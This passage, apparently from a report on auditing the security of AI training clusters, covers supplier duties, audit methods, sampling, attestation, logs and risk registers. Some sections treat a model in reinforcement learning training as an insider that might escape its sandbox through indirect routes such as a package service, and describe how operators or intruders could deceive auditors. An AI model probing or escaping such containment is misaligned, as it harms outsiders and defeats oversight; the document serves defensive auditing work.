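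The contract can shift these duties. Frontier developers usually rent bare metal (whole servers without the rental company's software) and restrict the rental company to read-only access. The developer then takes over much of what the second row assigns to the rental company.

Some duties can go undone because they are split between two parties. Suppose the maker of the accelerators publishes a fix for a firmware flaw. The rental company has to restart the servers to install it, but the developer is three months into a training run and asks for a delay. The rental company has a record of offering the fix, and the developer's records list firmware as the rental company's job. Each could pass its own audit while the flaw remains unpatched for the rest of the run.

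One control in SP 800-53 requires purchase contracts to identify who is responsible for security, and another requires main contractors to pass their security obligations on to subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues include both in the SL5 draft and extend the checks to a supplier's own suppliers and to their suppliers in turn. An auditor can test such contracts by choosing a few tasks, such as the firmware fix, and tracing each one to a named person with the authority to carry it out.

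A complete list of suppliers can be hard to find. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* names the companies that process its customers' data, including Cloudflare and Microsoft. It would not need to include a landlord or rental company that only supports training, so the auditor should ask for a separate inventory of training suppliers.

### Suppliers in a SOC 2 report

SOC 2 offers two ways to treat a supplier that performs part of the service. In the carve-out method, management leaves the supplier's services out of both the system description and the examination (Schneider Downs, *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*). Management must still disclose what the supplier does and which types of control it expects the supplier to have. In the inclusive method, the description also covers the supplier's controls and functions (HBS, *SOC Reporting Controls of Subservice Organization*).

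If the developer in the example carves out its rental company, the developer's report might list "the provider separates customers' networks" as an expected control, but the developer's auditor does not test it. A reader who wants evidence needs the rental company's own SOC 2 report, which may cover different months or a different data centre and may also carve out the landlord. In that case, the reader needs three reports to learn about one cluster, and an important assumption in the first may have no matching test in the others.

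Carving out is practical because a landlord with a hundred customers can hardly host a hundred auditors, and one good report that all the customers can read saves everyone work. Schellman, an audit firm, says one reason to carve out a supplier is that its full cooperation can be hard to get. Lorraine, in *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls*, a help page for compliance software, describes the inclusive method as uncommon.

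Including a supplier closes only part of the gap. The auditor examines the services that the description covers, so the audit may leave out the supplier's other customers, even when they share its network. It may also leave out the supplier's own suppliers. Neither method naturally extends to the maker of the accelerators, which sells a product rather than performing part of the service.

The accountants' institute also offers an examination of a company's whole programme for managing cybersecurity risk. According to the comparison on the U.S. Department of Labor's website, management is responsible for every control in the programme, including those that a third party operates, and the description must cover them all. In this respect, the examination suits a training cluster better than SOC 2 does.

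### What SemiAnalysis found at GPU-rental companies

A carve-out can conceal more when the suppliers have weaker security. Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026, while preparing a ranking of GPU-rental companies. They worked from a customer's position, looked only for publicly known flaws and misconfigurations, and interviewed providers and their customers about the parts they could not see.

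On one cluster, wrongly configured network keys let the testers list 532 machines and connection points on the internal network, some belonging to other customers. On another, they could see 80 machines while their own four could not communicate properly with one another. The second provider had also set up a single key that gave its holder full control of every server. Listing machines is much less serious than reading their data, but it shows an attacker what is on the network and suggests that the separation between customers is weak.

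A third provider's monitoring dashboard showed each customer only its own figures, but the credential behind it gave access to the logs and measurements of every customer, including banks, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, a provider was running software more than two years out of date on servers that its customers shared. The testers ran their own code in another customer's environment, which they had arranged to own for the test.

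One flaw arose because two companies drew the boundary differently. Some of Nvidia's network cards contain a small computer that can enforce the separation between customers. By default, the card treats the server's administrator as trusted. In a rented cluster, the administrator is often the customer the rental company is trying to keep separate. The testers had checked for this at only a handful of providers and found at least one server with the default still in place. Wiping a server between customers doesn't clean the card, so one customer's tampering could affect the next.

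These findings show what can go wrong but not how often, because Nanos and colleagues give no overall failure rate. SemiAnalysis also sells research on the industry and promotes its own testing tool in the article, so it has a reason to make the problem look serious. However, the testers told every provider what they had found, and in each case they either received written confirmation of a repair or verified it themselves within their 90-day limit.

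Many of the flaws matter only when customers share servers. A frontier developer avoids this by renting a whole bare-metal cluster, but the cluster may still share a network, storage or a monitoring system with other customers, and its network cards may have had previous users. An auditor also needs to know which of a provider's clusters were tested, because security can vary within one provider. Nanos and colleagues got very different results from two environments at Microsoft's Azure, one of the better-rated clouds.

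### Parties that distrust one another, and several sites

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way trust dilemma between users, model owners and operators. Each party would draw a different system boundary. Suppose a hospital adapts a developer's model to its patient records in a rented data centre. The hospital's auditor would treat the centre's administrators as possible attackers, the centre's auditor would treat the hospital's code as a possible attack, and the developer's auditor would distrust both the hospital and the centre.

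The same control can satisfy one of these auditors but not another. Guo and Tomlinson recommend confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data isolated during processing, even from the operator of the data centre. The developer and the hospital then don't have to trust the operator, but the operator has a harder time inspecting a job for malicious code. No boundary suits all three, so auditors have to state whose assets their opinion concerns and which of the other parties they assume to be honest.

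Training across several sites raises a similar problem about the connection between them. If the example cluster occupies two buildings in different cities, the auditor could hardly inspect every metre of fibre. Encrypting the traffic allows the cable to lie outside the boundary, as long as the encryption devices and their keys lie inside it. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two such devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. They leave open whether a long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state. An auditor might therefore accept an encrypted link when the assumed attacker is a criminal gang and reject it at SL5.

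Encrypting the link between the two buildings does not limit how fast data can move over it. At the previous section's limit of 250 kilobits per second, a two-terabyte checkpoint would take over two years to leave. If the buildings exchange updates of that size even once a day, they need about 185 megabits per second, about 740 times the limit. At that speed, an intruder who can send data over the link can move the whole model to the other building in a day. Both sites and the link therefore need the same protection, and the limit has to apply where data leave the pair. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by using disks for large transfers, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate that each day's training updates could be moved the same way.

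An audit opinion that covers both buildings also needs evidence from both. They may have different landlords, guards and local laws. Each may store complete checkpoints, in which case a thief could target the less secure building.

### Outsiders, insiders and the model

The system boundary defines where attacks have to be stopped, and the auditor also has to assume who might attempt them. Outside attackers, who range from amateurs to the state services that SL5 is meant to stop, must first gain access. Insiders, such as employees, contractors and the rental company's administrators, already have access and can misuse it deliberately or by mistake. The model in a reinforcement learning run also starts inside the boundary, where it executes code with its job's permissions.

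Guo and Tomlinson therefore count agents among the insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo about models that government agencies use, goes further and calls the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. That seems too strong for a training cluster, because many of the usual defences against insiders rely on the insider being a person. The SL5 draft's insider programme uses background forms, interviews with referees and personnel records that might reveal a grievance. A model has none of these, and the prospect of dismissal or prison doesn't deter it.

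Pistillo and colleagues propose substitutes: testing a model under adversarial conditions, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if it evades both. Testing is a weaker safeguard for a model in training than for one deployed in an office, because the model keeps changing after each test and needs its access to learn. Security during training therefore depends more on monitoring and controls. The operator can monitor a model more closely than it can monitor staff, because it can record every command the model issues, which few employees would tolerate.

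These attackers can also work together. For example, an outsider may be able to direct the model without logging in to the cluster, by poisoning the training data or hiding instructions in a document the model will read.

Auditing against outsiders and employees involves many checks on who can access the cluster. When the assumed attacker is a model already inside, it is just as important to check what the cluster can connect to. SP 800-53 distinguishes access controls, which govern who may use information, from information flow control, which governs "where information can travel". An auditor worried about theft already examines some outbound routes, but mainly those that could carry a checkpoint. A model can harm third parties through a route far too slow to carry its own weights, because the commands for breaking into another computer may take up only a few kilobytes. A bandwidth limit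 that stretches the copying of a checkpoint to two years would let those commands through in less than a second.

The auditor also has to look beyond direct connections. Suppose a sandbox in the example cluster can contact only three services: a package service, a job scheduler and a results store. The sandbox has no direct internet access, but the package service does, and the results store accepts logins from the office network. For each service, the auditor should list what it can reach, which credentials the job holds for it, and whether other sandboxes can read what the job writes there. In the OpenAI case, such a list would have had to include agents in later runs.

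### Whether containment belongs in a security audit

An auditor might object that a model's behavior is a matter for the developer's safety team. Security deals with adversaries, and a model that leaves its sandbox while trying to finish a task may have no hostile purpose. Auditors who know firewalls and access lists have no special insight into why a model behaves as it does. Misalignment, in which a model's goals differ from what its developers intended, is an unsolved scientific problem, and an auditor cannot judge a system against criteria that nobody knows how to write. In addition, most official definitions of an insider refer to a person, which excludes a model.

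Under the definitions that Pistillo and colleagues review, an insider must have authorised access and cause harm, but the harm can be accidental, so a hostile purpose is not required. The US government's definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". An employee who accidentally sends confidential files to the wrong address still creates a security incident, and the auditor does not have to explain the employee's state of mind. The victim of an intrusion also has the same damage to repair whether a person or a model carried it out.

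The measures that contain a model are also mostly ordinary security measures, such as isolated networks, narrow permissions and logs the job cannot edit. An auditor can test them without a theory of misalignment by assuming the model will try to escape. Leaving them to the safety team would split responsibility for the same firewall between two groups, which is how the package service in the earlier example was overlooked.

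The objection is more convincing when a model does harm without crossing a boundary. A model might write subtly faulty research code using only the permissions it is supposed to have, and examining network routes would not reveal this. Judging whether a model is likely to do so requires the safety team's methods. The auditor also needs the team's help to decide how capable an attacker to assume, because a sandbox that contains a model with little hacking skill may not contain one that can discover new software flaws. RAND's security levels describe human attackers and organisations, so the developer and auditor have to agree separately on what the model can do before they can judge whether its sandbox is strong enough.

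## How auditors test whether controls work

After the auditor and operator agree on the boundary and the assumed attackers, the auditor checks whether the controls work. US government practice follows SP 800-53A, the companion to the control catalogue SP 800-53. NIST (2022) issued the current edition in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. An unofficial online copy, *800-53a*, gives its three methods as examine, interview and test.

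Examining means reading, inspecting, observing or analysing something, such as a policy, a configuration file or a backup in progress. Interviewing means talking with people, alone or in groups, to clarify a point or find out where evidence is. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one. For example, an auditor who watches the nightly backup is examining it, while one who asks for a backup of a chosen file at noon is testing it.

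Before using any of these methods, the auditor splits the control into statements that are either true or false. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), which covers organisations that hold sensitive government information, splits a rule on privileged accounts into three statements. They are that the organisation has defined who may have such accounts, that nobody else has one, and that the holders use ordinary accounts for ordinary work. The assessor marks each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second mark can mean either that the control failed or that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. If an operator withholds the logs needed to check a statement, the assessor should therefore mark it "other than satisfied".

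The auditor also chooses the depth and coverage of the tests, setting each to basic, focused or comprehensive. A basic test of the two-person rule might be a single attempted export. A comprehensive test assumes substantial knowledge of the mechanism's internals, so the auditor would start from the approval software's source code and try cases its programmers may have overlooked. Auditors rarely need to apply every method to every object. According to SP 800-53A, the quality of the results depends on the auditor's reasons for choosing particular methods and objects.

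### Three methods on one control

Take the criterion that no single person can copy a checkpoint out of the cluster. An auditor could split it into four statements:

1. The operator has identified every route by which a checkpoint can leave.
2. On each route, the system blocks the copy until two people have approved it.
3. The two approvals come from two different people.
4. No single person can switch off or change this mechanism.

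The auditor first examines network diagrams, backup settings, the approval software's configuration and the list of approvers. Some routes by which checkpoint data could leave the building are easy to miss in these documents. For example, if the supplier takes back faulty disks under warranty, pieces of a checkpoint may leave with them. Comparing the approvers' accounts with staff records may show that 14 accounts belong to 12 people, which would make the third statement doubtful before any testing.

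Documents mainly record what somebody intended, and the operator usually decides which ones to hand over. A configuration file might come from a test system, or an engineer might have changed the setting since. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview* distinguishes looking directly at a mechanism from reading someone else's description of it. An auditor who watches an administrator open the settings on the live system has much better evidence than one who receives a screenshot by email.

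Interviews can reveal routes that no document lists. The auditor should interview the people who move checkpoints and replace disks separately from their managers, and ask what they did the last time a checkpoint had to move at night and nobody was awake to approve it. If they used an emergency account that skips the second approval, the auditor should check that account too. NIST's guidance on dual authorization, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, advises organisations to consider rotating the duty of approval to make collusion harder. An auditor can ask who approves whose requests to find out whether the same two people have been approving each other's for a long time.

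People interviewed in an audit can be mistaken, protect colleagues or give rehearsed answers. Managers tend to describe the policy rather than actual practice, often because nobody has told them about exceptions such as an emergency account. An interview alone is therefore poor evidence that a control works, though it can be enough to show that a control doesn't work.

The auditor creates a dummy checkpoint, a file of random data with the size and format of a real one, and writes down the expected result of each test in advance. The system should refuse all of the following attempts. One administrator tries to export the checkpoint alone, then with two accounts, then with the emergency account. Another tries to restore a backup to a machine outside the cluster. A third obtains two approvals for a harmless file and tries to substitute the checkpoint before the transfer starts. Someone with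 full rights over the approval software tries to lower the number of required approvals from two to one.

A refusal can also be misleading. The export may have failed because the outbound link was down or the file exceeded a size limit, so the auditor also needs to see the same export succeed with two valid approvals. The operator may have tightened the settings for the day, or provided a copy of the storage system that differs from the real one. The test also covers only the routes on the list, so if the auditor forgot the disks in the technician's van, six correct refusals would not show whether that route is blocked.

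The methods will sometimes produce conflicting results. For example, a policy may require two approvals and the live system may enforce them, but an engineer mentions that the night shift keeps a colleague's security key in a drawer. One person could then give both approvals, and the system would still pass every test because it received two valid approvals each time. The auditor could look for approvals from people who were on leave that night. Ross and Pillitteri call the end product of an assessment an assurance case, a body of evidence organised into an argument that a claim about the system is true. The shared key defeats the argument that two people approved each action, however many attempts the system refused.

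### What a clean sample rules out

The storage system enforces the two-person rule in one place, but many other controls have to work on every server. The example cluster has 12,500 servers with four accelerators each. A criterion might require the small management computer in each server to accept connections only from the management network. An auditor who checks 60 randomly chosen servers by hand and finds all 60 correct could still have missed hundreds of misconfigured servers.

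If a fraction *p* of the servers is misconfigured, a randomly chosen server is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all correct with probability of about (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, the auditor sets this probability to 5% and solves for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If none of 60 randomly sampled servers is misconfigured, the 95% upper bound on the misconfigured share of the cluster is 4.9%. If the true share were higher, a sample of 60 would contain no misconfigured servers less than one time in twenty.

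| Servers sampled, none faulty | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Faulty servers compatible with the result, out of 12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 1,400 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 12 |

(The formula slightly overstates the bound when the sample is a large share of the cluster, as in the last row.)

The figure of 600 servers is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. But an auditor who writes "we tested 60 servers without exception" has not ruled out that the control fails on 600 servers. One failure among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%, or about 960 servers, and repairing that server does not fix any others. The size of the cluster hardly affects the percentage. In a cluster ten times as large, a clean sample of 60 would still give a bound of 4.9%, or about 6,000 servers.

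The calculation holds only if the auditor draws the sample at random from a complete inventory. The calculation is invalid if the operator picks the 60 servers or learns of the choice a week ahead. NIST's overview describes basic coverage as a representative sample, focused coverage as one that adds specific items of importance, and comprehensive coverage as a "sufficiently large" sample, but it does not specify a size. On a training cluster, it makes sense to add specific items, such as servers that have just come back from repair, but they don't count towards *n* because the auditor did not choose them at random.

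Random sampling works well for finding misconfigurations because mistakes tend to repeat. A faulty installation script may set up hundreds of servers wrongly, and 60 random checks would probably catch at least one. An intruder may need only a single server. If one of the 12,500 servers carries malicious firmware, a random sample of 60 has a 0.48% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to sample 11,875 servers, so it would be simpler to check them all. The intruder can also make the infected server look clean during an inspection, in which case a larger sample would not help.

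### Checking every machine

Where a computer can read a setting, checking it on all 12,500 servers takes little more work than checking it on 60. The previous edition of NIST's SP 800-53A described the Security Content Automation Protocol, a set of common formats in which tools can collect and compare configuration settings, installed software and the state of protective measures. Automatic checks can also run every day, which matters on a cluster whose software changes weekly. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous automated monitoring for things that change fast, such as configurations, and periodic deep assessments for slower ones, such as governance and safety culture.

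Checking every server removes sampling error but not other errors. If the script reads the wrong setting, the results will be wrong for all 12,500 servers. Some servers will also fail to respond because they are broken or under repair. If 250 don't respond, the auditor should report 12,250 servers checked and 250 unknown. A careful intruder would want compromised servers to be among the unknown ones, so the auditor can ask which of the 250 also failed to respond last week and have someone inspect those in person.

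Sampling is still useful as a check on the automation. The auditor can pick 60 servers at random, read the setting on each by hand and compare the results with the script's. Sampling also remains the only practical method for checks that a person has to do, such as inspecting seals and cables or reading the paperwork behind a change. If a script checks for infection by querying the server itself, an infected server may return a false answer. Signed hardware measurements are meant to solve this problem.

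### Signed measurements of firmware and software

In this technique, usually called remote attestation, a protected chip provides evidence of which software a server has started. A hardware root of trust already checks start-up software, and attestation adds a record that an outsider can verify. As the server starts, each piece of software calculates a fingerprint of the next piece and stores it in the chip before handing over control. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if even one bit of the software changes. Later software can add fingerprints but cannot erase earlier ones.

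To request a report, the auditor sends the server a new random number. The chip signs that number together with the stored fingerprints, using a key that never leaves the chip. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then compares the fingerprints with a list of known good versions. The random number prevents the server from replaying an old clean report.

Suppose the auditor requests a firmware fingerprint from all 12,500 servers. Of these, 12,380 return a fingerprint that matches the current firmware, 90 return one that matches the previous version, and 30 return no valid response. The 90 are probably a finding about slow updates, and each of the 30 needs its own explanation. For the other 12,380, the auditor has good evidence that a genuine chip recorded the approved firmware at start-up. This evidence is much stronger than the operator's word or an ordinary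 scan.

A matching fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't make it safe. If the approved version contains a flaw, all 12,380 servers have it and still pass. The measurements are also taken at start-up, and a server may not restart for weeks during a long training run. An intruder who takes over a running program in that time can leave the fingerprints unchanged. The report omits parts that nobody measures, so the auditor has to ask whether it includes the network card, the accelerator and the management computer or only the main processor's firmware.

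Other gaps lie outside the server. The operator may have supplied the known-good list and could have put a bad version on it, so the auditor should get the list from the manufacturer or calculate the fingerprints from source code. A valid signature proves that a genuine chip produced it, but linking that chip to a particular machine requires an inventory made when the hardware arrived. The auditor also has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key with laboratory equipment. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker is a criminal gang, but may not be if the attacker is a state with access to the building.

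Attestation is more useful combined with a test than alone. An auditor can spend a whole day testing the two-person rule on one storage server but can hardly do the same for 400. If signed reports from all 400 show the same approval software and settings, the result for one is reasonable evidence for the others. This works only if the chip measures the settings as well as the program. Otherwise, two servers running the same software would produce identical fingerprints even if one required two approvals and the other required only one.

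### Logs that an intruder cannot quietly edit

Most evidence of whether a control worked throughout a period comes from logs, which administrators can often edit. One remedy is to send each record immediately to a separate system, run by different administrators, where records can be added but not changed. SP 800-53 also has an optional control that requires two people to approve certain actions on logs. Tenable's *DUAL AUTHORIZATION* reproduces its text, which lets the organisation apply the rule to moving records, deleting them or both.

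The operator can also link the records by including in each one the fingerprint of the record before it, so changing a record from March would alter every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole system could still recalculate the entire chain, so the operator gives the latest fingerprint to the auditor every day. The auditor doesn't need to see the log at that point, and the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about its contents. In August, the auditor can recompute the chain and compare it with the fingerprints received in March to check whether the March records have changed.

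These protections don't ensure that a record is accurate when it is first written. A compromised server can send false records, which the log system will preserve unchanged, or send no records at all. Numbering the records and having each server report every minute, even when nothing has happened, reveals whether records are missing, though not whether they are false.

Auditors can often learn more by comparing a log with a source that the same intruder is unlikely to control. In the example cluster, the storage log lists 40 exports of two terabytes each in six months, or 80 terabytes. If the outbound network counters show 86 terabytes after the auditor subtracts all other known traffic, six terabytes are unexplained, enough for three checkpoints. The cause may be innocent, such as interrupted transfers that restarted. But the auditor could not have found the discrepancy by sampling from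 the 40 listed exports, because an unrecorded export is not on the list.

Guo and Tomlinson want operators to keep chain-of-custody records that track data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights, and they acknowledge that the reporting must not slow down training. An operator could keep similar records for checkpoints, covering each copy's creation, location and deletion. An auditor could then ask where all the copies of a given checkpoint are, which is a better question than whether anyone has exported one.

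All the evidence described so far is weaker if the operator is trying to deceive the auditor. The operator could show the auditor a storage system that isn't the one in use, or leave a second outbound link off the diagram. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels according to how little an auditor has to take on trust. They regard the first as the peak of current practice. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A present-day audit of a training cluster is therefore most informative when the operator is honest but may be mistaken.

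### Penetration tests as evidence

SP 800-53A suggests treating penetration tests as a way to understand a system better, uncover weaknesses and indicate how much effort an adversary would need, rather than as a way to verify the system's security features. An auditor who receives a penetration test report should therefore read the scope before the conclusion. The guide lists six things a scope must define.

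| Element of the scope | Possible choice for the example cluster | What the test then leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Storage and management zones | Routes through the office network |
| Attack surface | Servers, accounts and approval software | Disks and other physical routes |
| Attacker | An engineer with an ordinary account | An administrator, or a model in a training job |
| Objective | Move a dummy checkpoint outside the cluster | Tampering with the training run |
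| Effort | Three people for four weeks | What a larger or more patient team could do |
| Rules of engagement | Do not interrupt training | Attacks that would need a server to restart |

Each of these choices is reasonable, but an operator who wanted a clean report could narrow all of them slightly. The auditor should find out who set the scope, whether the testers had helped to build the system, and whether the operator edited the report. An effective test also produces a verifiable and reproducible log of everything the testers did, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the summary.

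A successful attack is very strong evidence that a control does not work. If one tester with an ordinary account gets the dummy checkpoint out, the system fails the criterion that no single person can do so, no matter how many other tests it has passed.

The value of a failed attack depends on how the testers spent their time. If they needed three and a half of the four weeks to get a foothold, they had only half a week to attack the two-person rule, and their failure is very weak evidence that the rule works. An auditor may therefore prefer to give the testers an account inside the cluster from the start. To test containment, the auditor could give them a training job's permissions and ask them to reach any computer outside the cluster. The testers' log is useful even if the attack fails, because the auditor can compare it with the operator's alarms. If 14 of the testers' actions should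 have raised an alarm and only five did, the auditor can report that the operator's detection missed nine.

The sampling formula doesn't apply to failed attacks. Testers try the attacks they know, so sixty failed attempts are not a random sample of all possible attacks. Auditors therefore can't use those failures to calculate the probability that the next attacker, who may use a new technique, will also fail.

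### Whether audits predict security

Customers who rely on an audit presumably assume that organisations that pass have fewer breaches than they otherwise would. This can't yet be tested for training clusters, because the standards written for them are still drafts. Even with finished standards, there would be too few clusters to test it well. If 20 audited clusters went a year without a theft of weights, the formula for clean samples would give an upper bound of 13.9% on the yearly rate of theft. Some of those clusters might also have had their weights stolen without anyone noticing.

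Evidence therefore has to come from other industries, where ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, SOC 2 reports and assessments against PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, are much more common. A comparison of breach rates at certified and uncertified companies would be hard to interpret, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Companies that seek a certificate may already be more careful, so a lower breach rate would not show that the audit helped. They may also be larger, hold more valuable data and notice more intrusions, which would make a useful certificate look harmful. A stronger study would follow companies before and after a law or a large customer forced them to get certified, because the decision would not have been their own.

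Claims based on investigations after a breach need similar caution. Finding that a breached company was violating its standard does not show that compliance would have prevented the breach. Investigators search thoroughly and know where the intruder got in. An equally thorough search of companies without a breach might find as many violations, so a fair study would have to examine both groups with the same effort.

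Comparing self-assessments with verified results gives a clearer answer to a narrower question, which is whether the self-assessments are accurate. It doesn't show whether accurate self-assessments mean fewer breaches. US government contractors are a natural group to study. *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), a draft that NIST made final in May 2026, allows the same procedures to be used for self-assessments, third-party assessments and government-sponsored assessments. An inspector can therefore use the same procedure to check each statement that a contractor marked "satisfied". If the inspector confirms 70 of 100, the contractor was too generous in 30 cases. The result only generalises if the inspector chose the contractors at random and not because they looked suspicious.

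Brundage and colleagues argue that letting companies assess themselves has a "checkered track record in many industries", and they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors. For training clusters, planting faults may be the most practical way to test that quality. Before the audit, the operator's security chief or a regulator hides ten harmless faults, such as a second account for one approver or a backup route without an approval step, then counts how many the auditor finds. Finding nine justifies some trust in the auditor on faults of that kind, but readers of a clean audit opinion would want to know if the auditor had found only three.

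## The register of identified risks

After a fault is found, the operator has to work out what harm it could cause, decide what to do and put someone in charge. The operator records all this in a risk register, a maintained list of identified risks with an owner, a rating, a decision and a status for each.

Operators usually keep three other lists that look similar to the register, so an auditor who asks for it may receive one of those instead. In the example cluster, the package service gives the sandboxes an indirect route to the internet.

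| List | How the weakness appears in it | When the operator closes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability list | "The package service runs a version with a known flaw" | After installing the patch |
| Incident log | "2 June: a training job reached an outside website" | After stopping the activity and restoring the service |
| Audit findings | "Criterion: no route from a sandbox to the internet. Observed: a route through the package service" | After the auditor confirms that the route is gone |
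| Risk register | "A model in training could attack other people's computers through the package service" | When the harm can no longer happen this way |

Once an engineer installs the patch, the vulnerability is closed, and the incident probably is too. But the entry in the risk register should stay open, because the service still sits between the sandboxes and the internet, and the next unknown flaw in it would reopen the route.

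Some risks belong in the register even though they appear in none of the other lists. For example, a state might steal the weights with a technique known only to its intelligence service. The operator has no flaw to patch, no event to log and perhaps no failed criterion to record, but it still has to decide how much to spend on guarding against such a theft.

### One complete entry

An auditor would expect an entry for the package service to look roughly like this.

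| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | Computers outside the cluster that belong to other people; the integrity of the training run |
| Threat | A model in a reinforcement learning run, or an intruder who controls a training job |
| Cause | Sandboxes depend on a service that also has internet access |
| Existing controls | No direct internet access from sandboxes; the service may download only from 30 approved sites; staff read its traffic log weekly |
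| Rating | Likelihood 4 of 5, impact 4 of 5, with the existing controls in place |
| Owner | Head of research infrastructure |
| Decision | Repair: build a separate package service for sandboxes, with no internet access |
| Due date | 30 June |
| Linked evidence | Incident of 2 June; audit finding 12; network test of 5 June |
| History of changes | 20 May: opened, likelihood 2. 3 June: likelihood raised to 4 after the incident. 9 June: decision approved by the chief security officer |

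The cause is the field that operators most easily get wrong. If an entry listed the cause as "outdated software", its owner could install an update and close the entry within a day while leaving the route to the harm in place. An auditor can test the wording by asking whether the harm could still happen without the stated cause.

The existing controls need evidence too, because they lower the risk rating. If nobody has read the traffic log since April, the recorded likelihood may be too low. The auditor should also ask the risk's owner whether they have the budget and authority to build a second package service, since a junior engineer who can only request one is a poor choice of owner.

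The history of changes helps the auditor detect whether the register was edited to look better before the audit. For example, lowering a risk's likelihood from 4 to 2 a week before the audit is suspicious unless a new test supports the change. The operator can protect this history as it protects its logs, by giving the auditor a daily cryptographic hash of the whole register.

### Four decisions

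The owner of the entry has four options, and may combine them.

Repair removes the cause of the risk, which here means building the second package service. That takes weeks and slows researchers down, so owners consider the other options.

The operator can also reduce the risk by shutting off the existing service's internet access except for one supervised hour a day, and by having an automatic monitor stop any job that sends the service unusual requests. These compensating controls make an attack harder and shorter, but they don't close the route. They make sense until the repair is done, and an auditor should be wary if they have no end date.

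Transfer moves some of the cost or work to another company. An insurer might agree to pay for damage to outsiders, or the GPU-rental company might take over the package service. Neither arrangement stops the model from reaching other people's computers. The victim of a break-in may get compensation more reliably, but compensation cannot restore the privacy of patients whose hospital records leaked. The register should therefore show the risk that remains after the transfer.

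Acceptance means that someone with authority decides not to fix the risk and records that decision. A usable record includes the reason, an expiry date and the events that would end the acceptance early. For the package service, it might read: "Accepted until 30 June because stopping the run would cost $2.4 million a day. This acceptance lapses if a job reaches the internet again or if a test shows a marked rise in the model's hacking ability." If an entry is four months overdue and has no new decision, the organization has in practice accepted the risk without anyone taking responsibility for it.

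### Accepting a risk to other people

A company can reasonably decide to risk its own money. If the job scheduler fails twice a month and a replacement costs more than the failures, the manager who pays for both can accept them. But with the package service, the company saves the money while strangers bear much of the harm.

For US federal systems, NIST describes an authorisation to operate as a senior official's explicit acceptance of risk, including risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation. The official answers to a government that can claim to act for those people, but neither the chief executive nor the head of research infrastructure at an AI company can make that claim.

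Companies often impose risks on strangers within limits that an auditor can check. A haulage firm doesn't ask every cyclist for permission to put a lorry on the road, but driving licences, vehicle inspections and speed limits restrict how much danger it may create. The equivalent standards for training clusters are mostly drafts, so an executive who accepts a risk to outsiders is also deciding how large that risk may be.

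Until such limits exist, the most defensible rule is probably that who can accept a risk depends on whom it could harm. A manager could accept risks of losses within the company, up to a fixed amount. Risks to outsiders would go to a board committee whose members aren't responsible for the training schedule, and each acceptance would last weeks at most. The committee should not be able to accept the risk from a sandbox escape route that a model has already used, because continuing the run would knowingly expose other people to that risk. Since the committee doesn't represent the public, a regulator or an outside auditor should see which risks it has accepted.

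### Scoring by likelihood and impact

A common way to rank the entries in a 300-entry register is to rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then multiply the two ratings. A rare but catastrophic theft of model weights scores 1 × 5 = 5. A scheduler crash that happens almost every month but does little damage scores 5 × 1 = 5. An operator who worked down the register by score would give both risks the same priority.

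The tie is defensible if each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. The five combinations below then have the same expected loss (yearly frequency multiplied by cost).

| Likelihood | Impact | Expected loss per year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (once in 1,000 years) | 5 ($100 million) | $100,000 | 5 |
| 2 (once in 100 years) | 4 ($10 million) | $100,000 | 8 |
| 3 (once in 10 years) | 3 ($1 million) | $100,000 | 9 |
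| 4 (once a year) | 2 ($100,000) | $100,000 | 8 |
| 5 (ten times a year) | 1 ($10,000) | $100,000 | 5 |

On these scales, the rare theft, the middling risk and the frequent nuisance all have the same expected loss. But multiplying the two numbers gives the middling risk a score of 9, nearly twice that of the rare theft. Adding them would give 6 in every row, because each step on the scales is a tenfold increase and the numbers therefore behave like logarithms. Where the scales consist of words such as "unlikely" and "severe", with no amounts attached, neither the sum nor the product has a clear meaning.

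The top level of the impact scale normally has no upper limit, which adds another distortion. If "5" means $100 million or more, a theft that would cost $10 billion also gets a 5. With a frequency of once in 1,000 years, that theft has an expected loss of $10 million a year, a hundred times that of the crashing scheduler, but the two risks still get the same score.

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, and each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox used mathematical analysis and found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Very different risks end up in the same cell. People also place the same risk in different cells, because they interpret labels such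 as "severe" differently and some dislike uncertainty more than others.

His most damaging result is that a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. In a simple grid, likelihood and impact both run from 0 to 1, and each is split at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are under 0.5 and medium if only one is. Weakness A has a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15, so it is medium, with an expected harm of 0.09. Weakness B has a likelihood of 0.4 and an impact of 0.35, so it is low, with an expected harm of 0.14. The operator would repair A first, although B's expected harm is more than 50% higher.

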